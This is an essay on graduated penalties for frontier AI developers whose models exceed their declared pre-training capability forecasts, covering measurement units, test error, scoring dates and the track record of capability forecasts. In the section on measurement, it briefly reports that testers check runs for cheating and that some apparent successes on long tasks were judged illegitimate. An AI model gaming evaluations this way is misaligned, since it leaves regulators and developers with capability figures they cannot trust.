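# Graduated penalties for AI models that exceed their forecast capabilities

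## Capability forecasts before training and the case for penalizing a miss

A capability forecast is a developer's prediction, made before training an AI model, of how the finished model will score on stated tests. A regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could require developers to put such a forecast on record. The level a developer formally states is its declared capability, which may differ from what its staff privately expect. If the finished model is more capable than declared, the difference is the miss. A graduated penalty rises with the size of the miss, from little or nothing for a small miss to a heavy penalty for a large one.

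The reason to consider fining a company for building a better product than it predicted is the order in which a developer builds, tests and protects a model, though such a fine seems odd at first.

### The timing problem

A government that wants to impose stricter duties on more capable models has to measure capability, which nobody can do before a model exists. But some of these duties are of little use unless they begin before that measurement. A thief can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place when training starts. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has to happen even earlier.

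The regulator also needs notice, because tests take time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation. The institute argued that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, because its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. A regulator who first hears of a new capability in the week of release may have no way to test it.

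Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, raises a further concern about the common proposal to tie safety measures to capabilities that a model has already shown. He argues that those capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in some capability that no one was measuring. He proposes using the forecast itself to trigger regulation.

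One way around the problem is to regulate by computing power. A developer has to plan and pay for its computing in advance, so it knows fairly well before training how much it will use. The European Union's AI Act partly does this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, which the law is meant to address. The chairs who drafted the safety rules under the Act wrote in a statement on the site *AI Act Documents* that the core of the legal definition is capability that matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models. They had drafted the rules on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under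 them. They thought the threshold may have suited the few models it covered when the Act passed but might soon become unsuitable.

Testing partly trained versions of the model helps more, because it gives a regulator a series of results instead of a single late one. But it can't show what security is needed before the first test, and developers often make a model considerably more capable after the main training run, through further training and better tools.

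Under a declared forecast, the developer states a capability level before training, and the duties for that level begin at once. If higher levels bring heavier duties, the developer can postpone or avoid them by declaring less capability than it expects, which is called shading. Shading saves the developer money from the first day. When the model later exceeds the declaration, the developer can say that the result surprised everyone, and in some cases such a claim will be true.

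Imposing the missing duties at that point does not undo the saving, and it may not undo the harm either, because no later security upgrade brings back stolen weights. So the case for a penalty goes roughly like this:

1. Some precautions work only if they begin before anyone can measure the model.
2. The developer knows more than the regulator about how capable the model is likely to be.
3. Without a penalty, the developer gains by declaring less than it expects.
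4. After training, the regulator can measure the model and compare the result with the declaration.

The second and fourth premises together make the scheme attractive, because the best-informed party makes the forecast and a later test checks it. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 follows a similar logic. It relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check what the companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a response to a dilemma about evidence: a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks.

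An outside agency could make the forecasts instead of the developer. Under Abaluck's scheme, the agency would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes, and each model would independently estimate the probability of specified dangerous events over the following months. The developer would then have no forecast of its own to shade, but the evaluators would first have to show that they can forecast well enough. Abaluck reports that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven human forecasters, and he lists predicting the benchmark scores of unreleased models among the abilities the evaluators would have to demonstrate. A laboratory that fears a high forecast could also hide information from the evaluators. He therefore proposes escalating consequences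 for willful concealment, from civil penalties through loss of permission to train up to criminal liability. These penalties address deceit, but they leave open what should happen to a developer who hid nothing and was simply wrong.

### What laws and bills require now

Two current texts come close to requiring a capability forecast. The older is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life and requires each signatory to sort risks into tiers. Each signatory must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must give reasons for it. These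 estimates are part of the framework document required by Measure 1.1 of the Code. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published example text for that measure.

A signatory to the Code forecasts when some model will cross a threshold, but a graduated penalty needs a forecast of how capable a particular planned model will be. The Code also doesn't penalize a signatory more heavily the earlier the model arrives.

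The newer text is the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on December 2, 2026, according to the Targeted News Service, which reprints congressional press releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the US Commerce Department, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim calls it the first bill to tackle the pace of AI progress directly, but says its biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

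Like a declared capability, a bound of this sort requires a forecast: before each training run, a company that has promised to stay under the bound must predict whether the run will exceed it. But a company that must stay under its own bound will want to set it high, while a company whose duties grow with its declared capability will want to declare a low one. If a regulator used one number for both purposes, these incentives would counteract each other, which might be useful.

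The other rules mostly concern models that already exist. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues describe two federal bills besides the SAFE AI Act: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before release, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version of her bill, which she has since revised, required developers to report publicly on the capabilities of a model they had already built, before or when deploying it.

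An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to the idea. The analysis *Thoughts on SB 1047*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the bill exempted models deemed unlikely to have hazardous capabilities. Such an exemption depends on a prediction, and a developer who predicts low capabilities avoids the duties. However, the exemption was all or nothing.

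As their sponsors and outside analysts describe them, none of these laws and bills scales a penalty to the size of a forecast miss. The July FRONTIER text set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the total could grow with the number of violations and with time, but not with the gap between forecast and result. The state laws cap total penalties at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. For the SAFE AI Act, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) but gave no scale. Some other statute may contain such a scale, and the SAFE draft could gain one. Proposals from outside the legislatures include *Certified Safe*, which would require approval before large training runs.

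Nobody can yet compare the designs by their results with AI developers, so the comparison has to rest on economic theory and on fields where people already pay for missing their own predictions or understating what they owe. For example, electricity markets charge generators for departing from their scheduled output, and tax authorities penalize large understatements of tax. The analogies are imperfect, partly because a power company forecasts every day and a frontier developer trains only a few large models a year.

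### Three designs and two errors

Under strict liability, the developer is penalized for any miss, however carefully it made the forecast. The regulator has to establish only the declared and measured capabilities, not what anyone believed.

Under fault-based liability, the developer pays only if its declaration was careless, reckless or knowingly false. The regulator therefore has to find out how the developer arrived at the figure and what its staff expected at the time.

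A tolerance band is a range above the declared level within which a miss carries no penalty. The regulator has to decide beforehand where the band ends and penalties begin.

A legislature could combine these, for instance by setting a band and applying a fault test to any result outside it. Considering them separately at first is useful because each handles luck differently. Luck makes the problem hard because a forecast that honestly states what the forecaster believes after reasonable work can still fall well short of the result.

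Any of the designs can punish a developer who forecast honestly and carefully (a false penalty) or spare one who deliberately forecast too low. The second error can also happen by luck. A developer might expect a strong model, declare a weak one, and then have a disappointing training run, which makes the declaration look like an accurate forecast.

Both errors do damage beyond the individual case. If false penalties are common, careful developers will pad their declarations, and the regulator will get inflated numbers. If shading usually goes unpunished, honest developers bear burdens that their competitors avoid. If the regulator sees only the size of the miss, it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A wider band, for example, protects more developers who were unlucky but also more who were dishonest. Better information about how the developer made its forecast could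 reduce both errors, but getting it would require an investigation.

### A running example

This example uses invented amounts of money and error sizes to show what each design does.

Capability is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. One unit is a doubling of that length. If a developer declares D hours and the tests show M hours, the miss in doublings is

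miss = log₂(M / D),

or zero when M is below D. A model declared at 16 hours and measured at 32 has missed by one doubling, and so has a model declared at 2 hours and measured at 4.

Honest errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), called the spread, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 doubling. Honest forecasts are therefore too high as often as too low. The result falls between half and twice the forecast about two times in three, and between a quarter and four times the forecast about 19 times in 20.

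The basic penalty is $100 million for each doubling by which a model exceeds its declared forecast, with fractions of a doubling charged in proportion. Declaring one doubling more costs the developer $20 million in added duties, so a developer who expects 16 hours and declares 8 saves $20 million. This would lose money if the model were certain to reach 16 hours, because the penalty would be five times the saving, but the model may fall short.

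The table assumes the developer declared 16 hours. The third column gives the penalty before any band or fault test reduces it. The fourth shows how often an honest forecaster would see a result at least that high. The last column gives the likelihood of exactly that result if the developer expected 32 hours but shaded the forecast down to 16, divided by its likelihood if the developer was honest.

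| Measured length | Miss in doublings | Basic penalty | Honest forecaster does this or worse | Likelihood under shading relative to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0 | $0 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 24 hours | 0.58 | $58 million | 28% | 1.1 |
| 32 hours | 1 | $100 million | 16% | 1.6 |
| 64 hours | 2 | $200 million | 2.3% | 4.5 |
| 128 hours | 3 | $300 million | 0.1% | 12 |

The last column is the shading developer's bell curve of errors divided by the honest developer's. The two curves have the same spread, but the shading developer's centers on a miss of 1, so the ratio for a miss of m doublings is e^(m − 1/2). This ratio rises with m, so a larger miss is stronger evidence that the developer shaded, which is one argument for grading the penalty.

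Even a large miss, though, does not establish that a developer shaded its forecast. Suppose the regulator initially believes that one developer in ten shades by a doubling and the other nine are honest. A miss of one doubling would raise the probability that the developer shaded from 10% to about 15%. A miss of three doublings, where the model handles tasks eight times as long as declared, would instead raise it to about 57%, still leaving about a 43% chance that the developer was honest but unlucky.

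The example simplifies several things. Real duties tend to increase in steps, so a developer just above a threshold might save a lot by lowering its forecast slightly, while one in the middle of a tier might save nothing. Real errors may have fatter tails than the bell curve, which would make huge honest misses more common than the table implies. Errors may also be correlated across developers. If a new training method makes every developer's model overshoot in the same year (a common shock), a large miss is much weaker evidence about any one developer's honesty.

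## How the size of a miss is measured

A model's measured task length depends on how the testing team measures it, and the team's choices can change the figure by as much as the misses in the running example. For simplicity, the example treats the figure as a plain fact.

Suppose a developer declares a forecast of 16 hours. Before training starts, the regulator must also fix the tasks, the test date, the tools the model may use, the amount of computing it may use on each task, and the tester. After training, the tester measures the model, and the regulator counts the doublings between the forecast and the result.

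METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. Its testers use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on time and on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and check the runs for cheating. They fit a curve of success against human task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

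Some measurement choices that look like details have a large effect on the penalty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so the rules have to say beforehand whether such runs count. The choice of tasks matters even more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones, and a factor of 33 is about five doublings. A regulator that took a declaration on one kind of task and tested on the other could charge or forgive $500 million at the example's rate, even if the developer had forecast perfectly.

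Choosing who tests the model is difficult because the developer knows best how to get good results from it but benefits from a low score, and might even test weakly on purpose. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) warns that evaluators who fail to draw out a model's full abilities will wrongly conclude that it lacks them. It calls for developers to state and justify their assumptions about testing, and for outside experts to review the justifications. Poor elicitation biases a penalty in one direction, by making the miss look smaller than it is. A reasonable arrangement would have the developer supply its best scaffold and an outside tester run it.

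### Units

The most familiar unit is the percentage point on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. However, the same gap in points can represent different amounts of improvement, depending on the score. A model that scores 60% instead of 50% fails 40 questions in a hundred instead of 50, a modest improvement, while a model that scores 99% instead of 89% fails one instead of 11.

Log-odds capture this difference. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They also connect to task length. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits:

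log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR lets β differ between models, though it found that a single shared value predicted unseen results better. With a shared β, each doubling of h adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. The table uses an invented β, at which each doubling adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and the example's penalty of $100 million per doubling.

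| Declared and measured score | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Gap in doublings | Basic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.8 | $81 million |
| 89% and 99% | 10 | 2.50 | 5.0 | $501 million |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 | $141 million |

In log-odds, ten percentage points at the top of the scale count about six times as much as ten in the middle. This also magnifies the effect of faults in the test, as the last row shows. If one question in a hundred has a wrong answer key, the error could cost a developer $141 million near the top of the scale, compared with about $8 million near 50%. Log-odds therefore suit tests on which everyone expects a score near the middle.

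Doublings of task length are easier to interpret, and they have no ceiling except the length of the available tasks. But they are not equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so the penalty under the example's schedule would be $332 million for each. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which is somewhat reassuring for frontier models, whose horizons now run to many hours.

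A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it covers more ground than any single test. But Nguyen and Fithian note that the number isn't tied to anything outside the benchmarks, which makes a point on the index harder to interpret. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a moderate recent rise in the index brought a big rise in the research labor that AI can supply. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that top the index, on real tasks from the organization that publishes it, and none met that organization's standard for employees. A flat charge per index point could therefore be far too low in one part of the scale and far too high in another.

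Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same amount of warming. If that is right, a regulator can defend charging more for a larger miss, but it can't defend charging exactly twice as much for a miss of two doublings as for a miss of one on the ground that the model exceeded its forecast by twice as much. The regulator would have to base the rate on something else, such as the cost of the duties the developer avoided.

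Measuring a miss in risk tiers avoids the question of equal units but creates a worse problem at the tier boundaries. Suppose a tier runs from 16 to 64 hours. A developer who declares 15.9 hours and whose model reaches 16.1 has missed by a whole tier, but by only 0.02 doublings, which would cost $1.8 million on the basic schedule. A developer who declares 17 and whose model reaches 63 has missed by 1.9 doublings but no tiers. Tiers may be sensible for assigning duties, but they are a poor basis for setting penalties. For software and research tasks, doublings look like the best of these units. Many biology tests consist of questions with no natural length, so log-odds are the nearest substitute there.

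### Measurement error

A measured horizon is an imprecise estimate. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions, mainly because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. The result therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite, and running the model more times on the same tasks does not fix this problem. When METR left out the public tasks, the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, a drop of 0.74 doublings.

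A factor of 2 is one doubling. If it marks the edge of a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the measurement is about 0.5 doublings. In doublings, the gap between the measured and the declared level has two parts:

measured − declared = (true − declared) + (measured − true)

The parts are the forecast error and the measurement error. If they are independent, their variances add:

total variance = forecast variance + measurement variance

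With the example's forecast spread of 1.0 doublings and a measurement spread of 0.5, the total spread is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 doublings. This is only 12% wider than the forecast spread alone, so a better test would not narrow it by much. Measurement error has a larger effect on the chance of a large miss. An honest forecaster's chance of showing a miss of at least two doublings rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, and the chance of at least three rises from 0.13% to 0.36%.

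If a regulator estimates the forecast spread by comparing old forecasts with old test results, that spread already includes measurement noise. Adding the noise again would count it twice.

The two errors are not always independent, and sometimes they cancel. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or 1.2 doublings. But if the developer made its forecast by extrapolating from earlier models on the same tasks, an error that scales every model's horizon equally also scales the declared horizon, so it cancels when the regulator subtracts one from the other in doublings. This is a strong reason to use the same tasks for the declaration and the test.

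The method of analysis also needs to be frozen. METR's horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across different reasonable ways of fitting the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At the example's rate, an error of that size in the tester's code would change the penalty by $32 million.

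Measurement errors grow quickly once a model can do most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Treating this interval as a bell curve gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, which is generous because the interval stretches further up than down. The total spread would then be about 1.4 doublings, and an honest forecaster would appear to miss by two doublings or more about 7% of the time.

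Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and stronger models have since appeared. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used at the time. Every miss in the running example falls in that range. In October, according to Metavert, the newer frontier models still had no published horizons in the series.

METR extended the method on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The title of the post itself, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), continues with the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

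Longer tasks raise a test's ceiling but don't necessarily make its result more precise. Paying experts to complete very long tasks is hard, so testers often have to estimate the human time. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length, against a factor of about 3 for a single timed attempt. Some open-ended tasks also have no automatic score. On one such task, designing new AI evaluations, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but nobody can convert these ratings into doublings. For the strongest models of late 2026, then, a test can probably support a penalty for a miss of several doublings on software tasks, but I would be wary of a penalty that depended on a single doubling.

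### Which version of the model, and when

Further training and better tools keep raising a model's measured capability after the main training run. Letting the model use more computing power on each answer also raises it, because the model can then try several approaches and check the results.

How much further training adds depends on the subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared the scores of base models, which have had only the main training run, with the best scores that further-trained models reached on similar computing budgets. The base models were close to the best on a test of broad knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. The attainable mathematics score for a given budget also kept rising over time, so a declaration about mathematics goes out of date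 faster than one about knowledge.

The scoring date can therefore decide the penalty. Take a developer that declared 16 hours, with these invented results for one model:

| Scoring date | Measured length | Miss in doublings | Basic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the main training run | 8 hours | 0 | $0 |
| First regular use inside the company | 20 hours | 0.32 | $32 million |
| Public release | 24 hours | 0.58 | $58 million |
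| One year after release | 48 hours | 1.58 | $158 million |

The end of the main training run and the release date are both easy to identify, but testing at either point has drawbacks. A test at the end of the run leaves out most of the later gains. If the test waits until release, a company can use the model internally for months before it is scored, a thief can steal it during that time, and a model that the company never releases would never get a score. Waiting a year captures nearly all the gains, including those from outsiders' tools that the developer could not have foreseen.

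First regular use inside the company seems the best of the four times to test, provided the tester uses the tools and computing budget named in the declaration. It comes early enough for the result to matter, and by then the developer has usually finished its planned further training. The law would have to define regular use, since engineers try a model out from the day it runs, and specify which saved copy to test. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of small models on one science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved copies from training. Averaging the scores of several copies reduces that noise.

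Later gains in capability need different treatment. A developer planning another large round of training can file a new declaration first. Retests after release can raise the duties on a model but do not add to the penalty, because the results partly reflect what other people have learned to do with the model.

### Misses in several domains

A regulator will probably want separate forecasts for cyberattack, biology and autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human help). If a model exceeds its cyberattack forecast by three doublings and matches the other two exactly, the average miss is one doubling. If it instead falls 1.5 doublings short in each of the other two, the average is zero, even though the model may now be able to do serious damage to computer networks and its shortfalls elsewhere don't reduce that risk.

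Uneven progress of this kind is quite likely. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy for developers to train models. A composite index, like an average, can hide a jump in one subject if many other benchmarks barely moved.

Penalizing only the largest miss solves this, but it makes an honest forecaster more likely to be penalized by chance. With three independent domains instead of one, the chance that an honest forecaster in the running example misses by two doublings or more in at least one domain rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, and with ten it is 21%. The true figures would be lower, because a better model tends to be better at many things and so the errors are probably correlated to some extent. Adding up the misses instead would penalize the developer three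 times for a single improvement in training that lifts all three domains.

Misses in different domains are also hard to compare. METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a doubling in cyber may be much easier to forecast than a doubling in biology. One remedy is to divide each miss by the usual size of honest errors in its domain. This allows comparison of how surprising the misses are, but not how dangerous they are.

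Since the duties differ by domain, it seems simplest to separate the declarations and penalties by domain too. A developer that underestimated its model's biology skills skipped biology safeguards, and an accurate cyber forecast doesn't make up for that. The law could cap the total penalty if the developer shows that the misses had one cause.

Separate declarations still cover only the domains on the list. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can identify every way a future model might cause harm, especially when it acts on its own. If no level was declared for a skill, there is nothing to subtract from the measured result. A regulator could use the measured level of the developer's previous model as the default declaration, but only if that model was tested for the same skill.

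## How far honest forecasts miss

The running example assumes that the errors of honest forecasts have a standard deviation of one doubling. The best check would be a long series of forecasts made before training and scored afterwards, but developers have published almost nothing of the kind. The nearest case is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with far less computing power, up to 1,000 times less, and extrapolated it to GPT-4's average success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average followed a smooth trend, although success on some individual problems rose and fell as the models grew. But this is one forecast on one test, and developers have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

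The rest of the evidence is less direct. Some researchers predict a model's scores from smaller or earlier training runs, which is easier than what a frontier developer has to do. Others forecast how well the best AI models will do by a certain date, usually knowing much less than the developers do. A developer's own errors probably fall between those of these two groups.

### Predictions from smaller training runs

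Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters (weights) and fitted one equation to each of 12 benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the model's accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The researchers fitted the equation to smaller runs and then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

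These errors are also small when measured in doublings of task length. With the hypothetical slope used earlier, where each doubling adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success, an error of 2.0 points near the middle of the scale is about 0.16 doublings, and the GSM8K error is a little under 0.5. If frontier developers could forecast this well, a spread of one doubling would be far too generous.

However, the models all shared one design and one training recipe, and the researchers tested them before any further training. The error also depended on the choice of equation. A common alternative to predicting the score directly is to predict the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) and then predict the score from the loss. In one comparison, the direct equation was off by 1.5 points, while these two-stage methods were off by 4.4 to 4.7. A good fit to past runs did not guarantee a good forecast.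 On one science test, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than a direct one but predicted larger models less accurately. A developer has to choose its curve before seeing the result, so a poor choice can add to its forecast error.

Some tests have no trend that forecasters can use. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, as models improved at predicting text, scores fell, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise. Sudden jumps are a particular problem for a penalty because small models score close to chance before the jump, so the resulting forecast error is always an underestimate.

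Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend in one laboratory may not appear in another. Scores on a common-sense quiz improved steadily in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. Both groups had trained models on the same text, but they differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. This helps to reconcile the 39% figure with the small errors at Apple, where the researchers used well-known benchmarks and kept their recipe fixed. Even a careful forecast is close to a guess if the developer's own models have no established trend on the test.

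*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict scores over the last 80% of a training run from the first 20%. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for the usual logistic curves, even though those curves used the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of results.

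By the time 20% of the run is over, though, the developer should already have filtered the data and secured the weights. Hu and colleagues' finding about changes in method is more useful for a declaration before training. The error of the conventional curves was about four times as high on model families with different training data, sizes and designs as on repeat runs of familiar models. Four times the average error at Apple would be about 0.65 doublings.

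Zhang and colleagues tested whether the best scores at a given computing budget stay the same for later models. They used the models of one period to fit a line that 98% of further-trained models should fall below, then checked it against the models of the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was hard mathematics, where the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On a test of broad knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

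Nobody could have predicted the rise in mathematics performance from model size alone. These checks also covered only amounts of computing already in the older data, and frontier training runs often use more.

The errors in all these studies are therefore best read as a lower bound. A frontier developer often changes its data, model design and further training as it increases scale, and it may also plan to give the model new tools and more computing power per answer. A curve fitted to earlier models leaves out what these changes add. The developer can test each change on a small model first, but it must still forecast whether the improvement will hold at full scale, and that forecast has its own error.

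### Forecasts by people

The most useful human forecasts come from a survey with questions fixed in advance. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes how 421 people forecast the best scores any AI would reach by the end of 2025. They answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, about a year ahead. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. In the table, a positive error means AI did better than forecast, and the last column uses the same invented slope as before.

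| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Rough error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20 | +2.1 |

The conversion is crude because the true slope differs from test to test. A slope twice as steep would halve every figure in the last column. The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of machine-learning research problems and has no percentage score. The forecast score was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts.

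The Cybench forecast was the worst. Epoch AI guessed from respondents' reasons that some had not extrapolated the existing trend and that others expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores. The organizers had also told respondents that the best existing score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. That gap accounts for about 0.8 doublings, or some 40% of the error. A developer should know its own latest score, so it has less excuse for this kind of mistake.

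An out-of-date starting point also affected the forecast of AI companies' revenue, which can be assessed without assuming a slope. The median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, an error of 0.93 doublings. The survey gave their starting revenue as $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion, a difference of 0.45 doublings.

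Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than people expected. Some respondents had reasonably argued that scores tend to rise quickly once a test becomes tractable and that developers were working hard on this one. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated progress on the benchmark. It forecast a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, an error of about −1.3 doublings, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The same report estimates that, across all of the scenario's numerical forecasts, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

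Overestimates like these would attract no penalty, but the developer would have taken on heavier duties than its model needed.

The same scorecard shows another kind of honest mistake, an error in the forecasters' published graph. AI time horizons at 80% success grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model. A similar error could just as easily make a declared capability too low.

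Forecasts made further ahead did worse. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI results that later happened:

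| Result that AI reached | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The running example gives an honest forecaster the same 2.3% chance of a miss of two doublings or more. The superforecasters thought such results would be rare. It seems more likely that they underestimated progress, were overconfident, or both, than that the results were very bad luck. Forecasts about other technology were sometimes too optimistic. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

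The olympiad result was also partly luck, which can affect how any forecast about crossing a threshold turns out. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the AI systems solved were no harder than problems they could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and the forecasters would have looked much better.

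More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. At the invented slope, the 2026 forecast was about 2.2 doublings too low. But one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The chance error on that score is about 12 points, or 1.1 doublings, which could explain a good part of the miss.

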